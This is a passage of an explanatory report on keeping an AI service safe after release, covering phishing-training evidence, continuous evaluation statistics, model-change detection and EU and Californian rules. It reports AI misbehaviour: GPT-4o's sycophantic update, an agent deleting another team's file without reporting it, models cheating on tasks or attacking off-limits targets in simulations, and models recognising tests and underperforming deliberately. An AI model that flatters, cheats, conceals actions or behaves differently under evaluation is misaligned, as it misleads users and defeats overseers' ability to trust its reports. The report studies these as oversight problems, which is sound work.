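By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) credits continuous training with a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. The monthly rate of successful phishing fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. Comparisons between months are hard to trust when one email can fool 17 times as many people as another, as happened in San Diego. The paper's finding about new employees is more useful. They made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted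 for about a quarter of the successful attacks, which is a good reason to train people in their first week.

The wording of a lesson may explain some of the disagreement. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from stable differences between people, but clicking and seeing the lesson still seemed to raise the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The estimated rise was 6.2 points with a plain lesson, but it almost vanished when the page used emotional framing or rules of thumb and urged people to report suspicious mail. The researchers did not assign the lessons at random, and each lesson belonged to one particular email, so it is difficult to separate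 the lesson's effect from the email's. Still, rewriting a page takes little work and is probably worth trying.

Experts have not settled the matter. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, describe the value of phishing simulations as still hotly debated.

### Why a lower error rate is not enough

Suppose training cuts the chance that any one of the invented provider's staff falls for a given email from 10% to 8%, a slightly better result than San Diego's. If criminals send the email to all 2,000 people, the expected number of errors drops from 200 to 160. But the attacker may need only one. If *p* is each person's chance of error and *n* the number of people, and the errors are independent, then

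chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *n* = 2,000 people, the chance that at least one makes an error is over 99.99% at either error rate. To lower that chance to 50%, the provider would have to reduce each person's chance of error to about one in 2,900. Even the least effective email in San Diego fooled about one person in 55.

Reducing *n*, the number of employees with access, lowers the risk more than training does. Suppose the attacker wants the supplier's key and 20 employees can read it. The chance that at least one of them falls for the email is 88% before training and 81% after it. If the provider instead lets only three people read the key and trains nobody, the chance is 27%.

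The provider can also make each error less harmful. Ho and colleagues suggest requiring a physical device as well as a password at sign-in, and using password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Both can protect someone who has already clicked a phishing link.

Warnings on suspicious emails looked very effective in the 2021 trial. Lain and colleagues divided staff into three groups of about equal size. Staff who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some people may have learned that a warning meant a test.

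The formula doesn't account for how one employee's report can protect the others. The same company gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate from these figures that if criminals targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and one of them would very probably do so within five minutes.

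At the same rates, an email to all 2,000 of the invented provider's staff would bring 160 to 500 reports, including 16 to 50 in the first five minutes. The security team could then delete the email from everyone's inbox. If half of the 160 errors would have happened after that point, deleting the email would prevent 80, twice as many as the training did. An early report also gives the team time to reset the passwords of people who have already fallen for the email. In the break-in that Anthropic described, the criminals took about three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control.

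Software sorted most of the reports, so only about 1.5 emails a day needed a person's attention, in a company where 21,000 people had the reporting button. But of the people who fell for a fake email and saw no training page, only 6% reported it straight away. Colleagues' reports make up for this when a fake email goes to many people. If a criminal writes to a single engineer, the engineer has to be willing to admit the mistake, because nobody else can raise the alarm. Copying a manager on warning emails might reduce clicking, but it might also make people slower to admit mistakes, and that harm would outweigh the benefit.

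More training may not lead staff to report more suspicious emails. At the financial technology firm, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked in 36 to 55% of campaigns, and training did not significantly increase that share. Staff in the 2021 trial reported more after the company confirmed that an earlier report was correct, although the groups compared were not purely random. In the 2024 trial, promising staff a box of chocolates made no observable difference to reporting. An easy-to-use report button and prompt replies seem more likely to increase reporting than another course.

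### Skills that a phishing test does not measure

A provider could fairly object that these trials measure the wrong thing. Phishing catches people in a hurry, and Lain and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it is more a problem of attention than of knowledge. The engineer who loosened the filter had plenty of time but didn't know something they needed to know, so training might well help in that kind of case.

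But none of these trials took place at an AI provider, and none tested whether training makes engineers better at changing models or evaluators better at marking answers. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their 2021 results would apply even to software engineering companies. A provider that wants to know whether its specialist courses work therefore has to test them on its own staff.

The invented provider could give 40 engineers, half of whom have taken the course, a filter change that looks harmless with the March model but is harmful with the current one. Suppose 16 of the 20 trained engineers ask for new tests, compared with 8 of the 20 untrained ones. That is a gain of 40 percentage points, but with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 68. A test this small could not reliably detect small gains. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed almost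 2,700 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five points, which is more than the provider's entire staff.

### Incident drills

A drill can test the people who have to make decisions in an emergency. At 10:00 one morning, the organiser tells the invented provider's team that somebody is using the supplier's key from an unknown address. Cancelling the key would stop the thief but also cut off the assistant, which handles about 700 conversations a minute. The organiser times how long the team takes to find someone with the authority to cancel the key, and notes whether anyone saves the logs and whether the supplier's emergency number works. These results would be useful to the provider even if the staff learned nothing from the drill.

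Measuring whether practice helps is harder. If the team takes 90 minutes in the first drill and 40 in the second, it may have become better at handling incidents or may just remember the scenario. Using a different scenario the second time would be a fairer test. The phishing trials don't settle whether drills shorten real incidents, but they do suggest a risk in making drills realistic. The company in the 2021 trial had to cancel a simulated chief-executive fraud, a scam in which criminals typically pose as the boss, because it confused staff.

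### Reviewers who trust the software too much

People who review alerts often see a software recommendation before they reach their own verdict. Suppose the software recommends a verdict on 1,000 alerts and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation will be right 95% of the time, which looks excellent, but will have caught none of the software's errors.

Real records can be just as hard to interpret. In the 2021 phishing trial, administrators reviewed 689 of the software's verdicts on reported emails and overturned 50, or 7%. The software may have been right about the other 93%, or the administrators may have deferred to it. The trial's data can't show which, because the researchers treated the software's verdicts, as corrected by the administrators, as the truth.

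The invented provider could find out by planting alerts with recommendations that it knows to be wrong. It should also count how often reviewers reject good recommendations, because a course on the dangers of automation may make them suspicious of all recommendations. If a trained reviewer catches 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations but overrules 40 of the 950 correct ones, total errors rise from 50 to 60. The course may still be worthwhile if most of the 30 were missed attacks and most of the 40 led to only a few minutes of needless investigation.

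## Continuous evaluation: testing a service while it is in use

Continuous evaluation is the repeated testing of a service in use against a fixed standard. Just as a provider can test a reviewer by planting alerts with known answers, it can test its whole service by repeatedly giving it cases with known answers and checking whether the results change. The aim is to detect drift, which is a change over time in a system's behaviour, inputs or settings. Drift can be too small to distinguish from ordinary day-to-day variation in the service's answers.

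### The test loop

The invented provider might start with several thousand test cases, including ordinary questions with expert-checked answers, the 500 dosing questions, and the 1,000 harmful requests from March. It also has to keep the marking standard constant, because a stricter marker would lower the score of an unchanged service. It then runs the cases several times on the current service to get a baseline, because the answers vary from run to run.

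After the first test, the provider repeats it on a schedule and at every material change, meaning one large enough that earlier findings may no longer hold. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes those are, so it is safer to run a short test on every change to the model, filter, instructions or servers, and the full test whenever the short one gives an unusual result. The test requests should travel the same route as a customer's, because staff who test the model directly will miss a fault in the filter.

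If the score falls past a preset limit, an alarm goes off and someone has to decide whether to roll back to the last version that passed. The hypothetical provider can restore its old filter in minutes but can't restore a model that its supplier has retired, which is another reason to secure advance notice of changes.

Releasing a change gradually limits the harm when tests miss a fault. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 1% of users get the new version first. A fault that spoils one conversation in 100 will then spoil about 100 a day instead of 10,000. The other 99% of users serve as a comparison group. But gradual release is poor at finding rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only a 63% chance of appearing on the first day, and someone would still have to notice it.

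### Live conversations and automated graders

The provider can also grade a random sample of live conversations, since prepared questions can't show what people are asking. It could grade, say, 500 a day, with the names removed and under the privacy rules it already applies to its logs.

Live scores are more realistic but harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of easy questions correctly and 80% of hard ones, and one question in five is hard. Its overall success rate is 92%. If the share of hard questions rises to one in three, the rate falls to 90%, although the assistant is as good as before. The score on the prepared questions would stay the same, so the provider can compare the two scores to tell a change in the service from a change in its use.

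Marking 500 answers a day would take an expert about 17 hours at two minutes each. Providers therefore use automated graders, usually language models with written marking instructions. These graders make mistakes, so people have to mark some of the same answers to find out how many.

Suppose the grader passes 97% of the answers that experts consider right, but also 30% of those they consider wrong. When the true success rate is 92%, the grader will report 91.6%, which looks excellent. When the true rate falls to 90%, it will report 90.3%. The two-point fall has shrunk to 1.3 points, because the grader waves through many of the new mistakes. If the two pass rates are known, the provider can correct for them:

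true success rate = (reported rate − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

The grader's pass rate for wrong answers is hard to estimate precisely. A random sample of 500 answers would contain only about 40 wrong ones, and if the grader passed 12 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. Staff should therefore seek out more wrong answers to test the grader on.

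The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a similar check on a language model that monitored other models' work for cheating. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cases of cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat its counts as lower bounds because it may still miss some cases.

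If the grader is itself a hosted model, its owner may update it, and the assistant's score will then change even if the assistant has not. Evaluators would detect this by having the grader re-mark the same few hundred expert-marked answers at each run.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the provider wants to know whether a change has cut its success rate from 92% to 90%. On a million conversations a day, that would mean 20,000 more bad answers. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the number of cases it needs in each group is approximately

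*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 0.92 to 0.90 requires about 3,200 cases before the change and 3,200 after it. With only 500 in each group, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 20%, so a provider would learn very little from a result of "no significant change". With the imperfect grader described above, the requirement rises to about 7,200 in each group.

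Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty then affect both versions equally. If 4% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 1,200 questions are enough to detect the drop in accuracy. However, the provider has to keep using the same questions, which become less useful over time.

### Testing every day without constant false alarms

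A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the provider runs it daily and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Staff who get a false alarm or two every month will soon stop taking alarms seriously. A stricter level would reduce false alarms, but to keep the monthly chance at about 5% with 80% power each day, each daily test would need about 6,500 cases in each group.

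Judging each day separately also wastes information, since five slightly bad days in a row are more suspicious than one. A cumulative-sum chart, a method E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each day's result departs from the expected one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the method as worth exploring for language models.

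Suppose the provider tests 500 fresh cases a day. At 92% success it expects 40 failures, and at 90% it expects 50. It picks the midpoint, 45, as its reference value. Each day it subtracts 45 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total. If the total would drop below zero, the provider resets it to zero, so that a long good spell can't cancel out a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total passes 20. In this example the service gets worse on the night after day 4.

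| Day | Failures in 500 cases | Failures minus 45 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 49 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 41 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | +5 | 5 |
| 6 | 51 | +6 | 11 |
| 7 | 47 | +2 | 13 |
| 8 | 51 | +6 | 19 |
| 9 | 49 | +4 | 23 (alarm) |

No single day had enough failures to trigger an alarm at the 5% level, which would take about 52. With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm roughly once in two years and take about five days, on average, to detect a fall to 90%. A fall to 80% would trigger an alarm on the first day.

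The chart depends on an accurate baseline. If the true success rate had been 91% all along, the provider would expect 45 failures a day, the total would rise and fall, and a false alarm would come within about three weeks on average. A baseline from one day's 500 cases could easily be wrong by one or two percentage points, while one from 20,000 cases would probably be wrong by less than 0.4 points.

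### OpenAI's flattering update

All these calculations assume that the provider is measuring the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

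The update's scores on prepared questions generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small number of users get the new version and staff compare the results with the old one. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good test results, and it decided to release the update.

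The A/B test probably could not have settled the matter. Its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had used the same kind of rating as a new training signal. People often like agreeable answers, so a model that has learned to please them tends to get good ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. The invented provider's new model and loosened filter raised the same problem.

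The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was a fast response to a fault that no test had covered, but a very large number of people had already used the model.

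OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates. If the old model had endorsed 10% of unwise plans and the new one 30% (invented figures), the missing sycophancy test would have needed only about 60 prompts per version to detect the difference.

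### Anthropic's three server faults, and a repeat

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had changed the model deliberately. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how faults in the infrastructure that runs the model made its answers worse.

On 5 August 2025, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected more than others, because someone whose request had gone to a wrong server would probably be sent there again. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in software that prepares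 the model for Google's chips, sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word.

Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback.

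A general quality test probably had little chance of detecting the routing error in the first weeks. Even if every misdirected request had got a wrong answer, a success rate of 92% would have dropped only to about 91.3%, and detecting that drop would take about 22,000 cases in each group. A test that ran on separate servers would not have found the error, however many cases it used. Simply counting the requests that reached the wrong kind of server would probably have found it sooner.

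Anthropic withdrew or corrected the faulty changes during September, although one cloud platform had not yet received its fix when the account appeared. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

This did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming agent to three more changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and reversed this on 7 April after users objected. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent seem forgetful. On 16 April the company added an instruction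 to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. A broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The model service was unaffected throughout, so continuous tests of that service alone would have found nothing. The faults were in the product built on top of it, the part that a company like the invented provider writes itself. Many of Anthropic's own staff were also using a different version from the public one. Some of the best evidence came from outside the company. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, though the company did not confirm everything in the analysis. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public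 version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's standing instructions. It will also hold changes that might make the model less capable for a waiting period, then release them gradually.

In both years, users noticed problems before the tests detected them. A provider should therefore treat complaints as data, perhaps tracking them on their own cumulative-sum chart. That would help distinguish a real rise in complaints from normal variation, which Anthropic twice described as difficult.

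### Detecting a changed model from outside

A more basic problem for the invented provider is that its supplier might replace the model without telling it. Running a full test every day to check for this is expensive. One public project that tested five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Two recent methods are far cheaper because they test only whether the model has changed, not whether it has got worse. One, published by Chauvin and colleagues in 2025, uses log probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some companies return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, record the log probabilities and repeat. They then average the figures for each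 token and measure how far the averages have moved between two periods. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the measurements between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the one they measured.

A single letter is enough because retraining a model on any subject usually changes all its weights, which also shifts its figures for unrelated prompts. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a short algebra test.

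The researchers watched 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three involved models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. The researchers had no list of true changes to check against, so they set a very strict threshold and may have missed some changes. Of the companies they asked, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

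In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its answers alone, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. They set the model to choose its most probable token every time and look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. An unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other on such a prompt, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the model always gives the same token.

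The researchers sample five of these prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed and each tie is even, each prompt has a one in four chance of returning the same token all three times, and the chance that all five do so is about one in 1,000. So if each of the five suddenly starts returning only one token, and this continues for days, the model has almost certainly changed.

They found at least one suitable prompt on 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In an earlier trial, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when a company redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

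This would work very well as an early warning for the invented provider, which could check its supplier's model every hour for about the price of a coffee a year and run the 3,200-case test only when it detected a change. The provider would still need scheduled tests, because neither method reveals what changed or whether users would care, and a change of hardware can look like a change of model. A supplier could also try to hide changes by recognising the monitoring requests and using the old model only for those, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

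### What the Code asks for after release

The Code of Practice commits its signatories, including the invented provider's supplier, to something like the test loop. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to run light evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose themselves, based, for example, on time or the number of users with access. The chapter's examples of safety measures include widening access gradually as monitoring results come in.

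Measure 3.5 deals with post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model once it is on the market to learn whether its risks are still acceptable. A signatory that builds its model into its own products has to monitor the model there too, which is sensible given what happened to Claude Code. Example methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, supporting public leaderboards, and watching malware and social media for signs of how people use the model. Signatories must take these examples into account but don't have to use any particular one.

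The measure is firmer about outsiders. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned
- the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, if there is one
- the version with the fewest safeguards

The last of these matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Someone who got round the safeguards could then use that ability, and an evaluator who had seen only refusals could not say how much harm might result.

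The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them for testing or publishing, provided that they follow rules such as not misusing users' data. It can ask them to delay publication, but normally for no more than 30 business days. The model may well change in those six weeks, so the published finding could describe a version that is no longer in use.

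These protections are useful, but the measure does not define "adequate", so one company might admit two evaluators and another 20. The duty also does not apply to a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Testing a model is also narrower than an audit, which may require access to the company's records and staff as well.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows why access to a version with fewer safeguards is valuable. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it a cybersecurity test in a simulated environment and turned off the classifiers that normally block attacks. The model attacked off-limits targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. With the classifiers on, the institute might have seen only blocked requests. Repeating this pre-release test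 on each new model gives outsiders a series of results to compare.

### Repeated outside testing: Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan does this in public. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 sets of tests. The company writes the tests, runs them on each new release and publishes every result.

One set of scenarios measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The set has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Among 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's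 GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A gap that wide can't be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less reliable, because the rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, the same as a model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8%. Two models with these scores might rank in a different order on another 25 scenarios.

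*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the tracker's results, and its title states the main argument for caring about them. The argument is plausible, but the cheating rate alone can't confirm it. That would require testing the same models on higher-stakes tasks. For a company choosing a supplier, the tracker is still a good guide to which models need the closest supervision. It is less useful for detecting drift, because Gray Swan tests new releases, and a quiet change between releases, like the GPT-4o update, might not lead to a new entry.

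### Stale, leaked and recognised tests

A fixed test set gets less informative with age, as the invented provider's March questions did once the schools signed up. The provider could replace a tenth of the questions every month with ones based on recent complaints and live conversations. But new questions may be harder or easier than old ones, which would change the score even if the service stayed the same. To account for this, the provider should run both sets on the same version of the service before switching.

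Test questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train models, which can raise a model's score without making it any better. Suppose a new version's true success rate has fallen from 92% to 90%, but it has seen a fifth of the test questions in training and gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 90% = 92%, so the test will not show the fall. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. Testing a model still sends even private questions to the company that runs it, so the Code's ban on training with evaluators' tests is an important protection. The invented provider is not an external evaluator, so it would need a similar promise in its contract.

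Models that can tell a test from real use are harder to evaluate. The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also asks signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. If an agent cheats in 10% of real tasks but recognises half of its tests and never cheats in those, testers will measure a rate of 5%. Running more tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be centred on 5%.

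Making tests more like real work should help, though a more capable model may notice smaller differences. Comparing test results with a sample of live use is a better safeguard. If an agent cheats in 5% of tests and 10% of real tasks, the tests underestimate its cheating, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. This comparison works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. For rare and serious misconduct, a provider may have to rely on tests alone.

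## Keeping a risk assessment up to date

A provider learns from test scores how often its service goes wrong. To decide whether those failures matter, it has to estimate who could get hurt, how often and how badly. That estimate, like the test scores, goes out of date when the model, the users or the safeguards change.

### One risk from start to finish

The invented provider has already identified the risk that its assistant gives wrong answers about drug doses, which happens with 4% of the 3,000 such questions users ask each day. Staff now write a scenario, a short account of how the error could lead to harm. For example, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child, the assistant answers with a dose several times too high, and the parent gives it without checking the label. The scenario divides the risk into steps that staff can estimate one at a time.

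| Step | Share that goes on to this step | Number per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone asks about a dose | | 3,000 |
| The answer is wrong | 4% | 120 |
| It is wrong by enough to injure someone | 5% | 6 |
| The user follows it without checking | 10% | 0.6 |
| The user or patient needs hospital treatment | 1% | 0.006 |

That comes to about 2.2 serious injuries a year. The first two rows come from measurements. The 5% comes from a pharmacist who judged one of the 20 wrong test answers to be dangerous, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. The last two percentages are guesses, which the provider could improve by surveying users and consulting poisons specialists.

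The provider then compares the estimate with an acceptance criterion, a limit that it should set before seeing the result. If the limit is one serious injury in ten years, the estimate is 22 times the limit. Engineers make the assistant look up doses in a pharmacists' reference work, which cuts the error rate from 4% to 0.4% and the estimate to 0.22 injuries a year. They also make it refer anyone who asks about medicines for which a small error is dangerous to a pharmacist. If this prevents four-fifths of the remaining injuries, the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) is about 0.044 a year, or one serious injury in 23 years.

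This estimate is less than half the limit, but if both guesses are only a third of their true values, the true figure is nearly 0.4 a year, four times the limit. A named manager should decide whether to accept that uncertainty or pay for better evidence. The estimate also leaves out people who get no answer from the assistant and find a worse one elsewhere.

The manager should record the decision and what would reopen it, such as a new model, a dosing injury or a new group of users. For example, if thirteen-year-olds start asking most of the dosing questions and follow 30% of wrong answers without checking, the residual risk roughly triples to 0.13 a year and exceeds the limit.

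### Indicators and thresholds

The provider can't redo the whole calculation every day, so it needs a few figures that show when to redo it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) describes two kinds, both taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as the number of dosing questions. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as the error rate after the engineers added the reference work. When the risk indicator passes a threshold, the control indicator has to meet a stricter one.

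| Dosing questions per day (risk indicator) | Highest acceptable error rate (control indicator) |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 3,000 | 0.8% |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 0.4% |
| 6,001 to 12,000 | 0.2% |
| More than 12,000 | The assistant stops answering until staff redo the assessment |

Each pair allows at most 24 wrong answers a day, which keeps the estimate at about 0.09 injuries a year, just under the limit. Separate thresholds would be less safe because, with one alarm at 6,000 questions and another at a 0.8% error rate, the estimate could reach 0.175 without setting off either alarm.

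The provider must also decide in advance what to do if the safeguard cannot meet the stricter threshold. Here the natural choice is to stop answering dosing questions until the safeguard can meet it. Stelling and colleagues' equivalent for frontier model developers is to pause development or release.

Checking a strict threshold takes many test questions. In the provider's set of 500 dosing questions, an error rate of 0.4% would produce two wrong answers on average and a rate of 0.8% would produce four, a difference too small to rely on. The provider would need about 5,800 questions in each group to tell these rates apart reliably, according to the formula for comparing two success rates.

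### What a clean record can show

If the provider has never heard of a dosing injury, it has less reason than it may think to lower its risk estimate.

Let *p* be the chance that any one conversation causes severe harm. If conversations are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

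(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a day of 1,000,000 conversations with no detected harms, the true rate could therefore still be 3 harms per million, or three a day. This assumes that the provider detects every harm. If its monitoring catches only 30% of them, the chance of a detected harm in each conversation is 0.3*p*, and the limit rises to 3/(0.3*n*), or 10 per million.

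A longer record with no detected harms is consistent only with a lower rate of harm, but it is still consistent with the same number of harms over an equally long period. After one year with no detected harms, the provider can rule out a rate above about three harms a year, or about ten if it detects 30% of harms. To show from its record alone that serious dosing injuries happen less than once in ten years, it would need 30 years with no detected injuries if its detection were perfect, or 100 years if it detected 30% of them. The service would have changed many times by then, and the count restarts after each material change unless someone can show that the change did not affect the risk.

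The formula can also understate the risk if harms cluster, because conversations with the same person are not independent. If 200,000 people hold the million conversations and the danger depends mainly on the person, *n* is 200,000 and the limit is 15 per million people. Harms can also take weeks to come to light, so a provider cannot conclude the next morning that a day was free of harm.

The provider has to estimate rare harms step by step because hospital admissions, unlike wrong answers, are too rare to count directly.

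### The Code's timetable and triggers

The invented provider's supplier has signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, so it must go through a similar cycle for systemic risks. It must also adopt a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and limiting those risks. The Code requires further reviews on fixed dates and after certain events.

| Task | When a signatory has to do it |
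| --- | --- |
| Lighter tests (Measure 1.2) | At trigger points it chooses, such as a stage of training or access to a new tool |
| Full risk assessment (Measure 1.2) | Before release, and whenever the model report needs an update |
| Framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it |
| Update to the model report (Measure 7.6) | When something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks, and at least every six months for its most capable models |

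In a framework assessment, the company asks whether its rules suit its models, including those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also lists every time it broke the rules, with the reasons. When it revises the framework, it has to record what changed and why.

Under Measure 4.1, which covers risk acceptance, the company normally defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It must include at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would require and includes an estimate of when a model will reach the next one, so the company should have a plan in place before then.

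The company also has to leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, improvements made after the tests, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the next tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the company's model completes 45%. If better prompting and new tools might each add 10 percentage points, raising the total to 65%, the company should act as though the model had already reached the tier. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to deal with it before going ahead, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

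The company's model report to the AI Office contains its case for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. Reasons to update the report include one of those conditions occurring, serious incidents, near misses, big changes in how people use the model, and new test methods that show the old results to be inaccurate. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish any required update before customers get the new version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company does not have to make the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

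Under this timetable, the supplier would have caught the weaker refusals of the March model's replacement only if it considered the change material. The supplier also chooses its own tiers and margin. It has to justify them, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk and allows estimates as vague as "moderate", so two signatories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The invented provider has no right under the Code to see the full report, so it should ask in its contract for the conditions that would reopen the assessment.

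### California's rules on internal use

A developer may use a model heavily inside the company before releasing it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot compare them over time.

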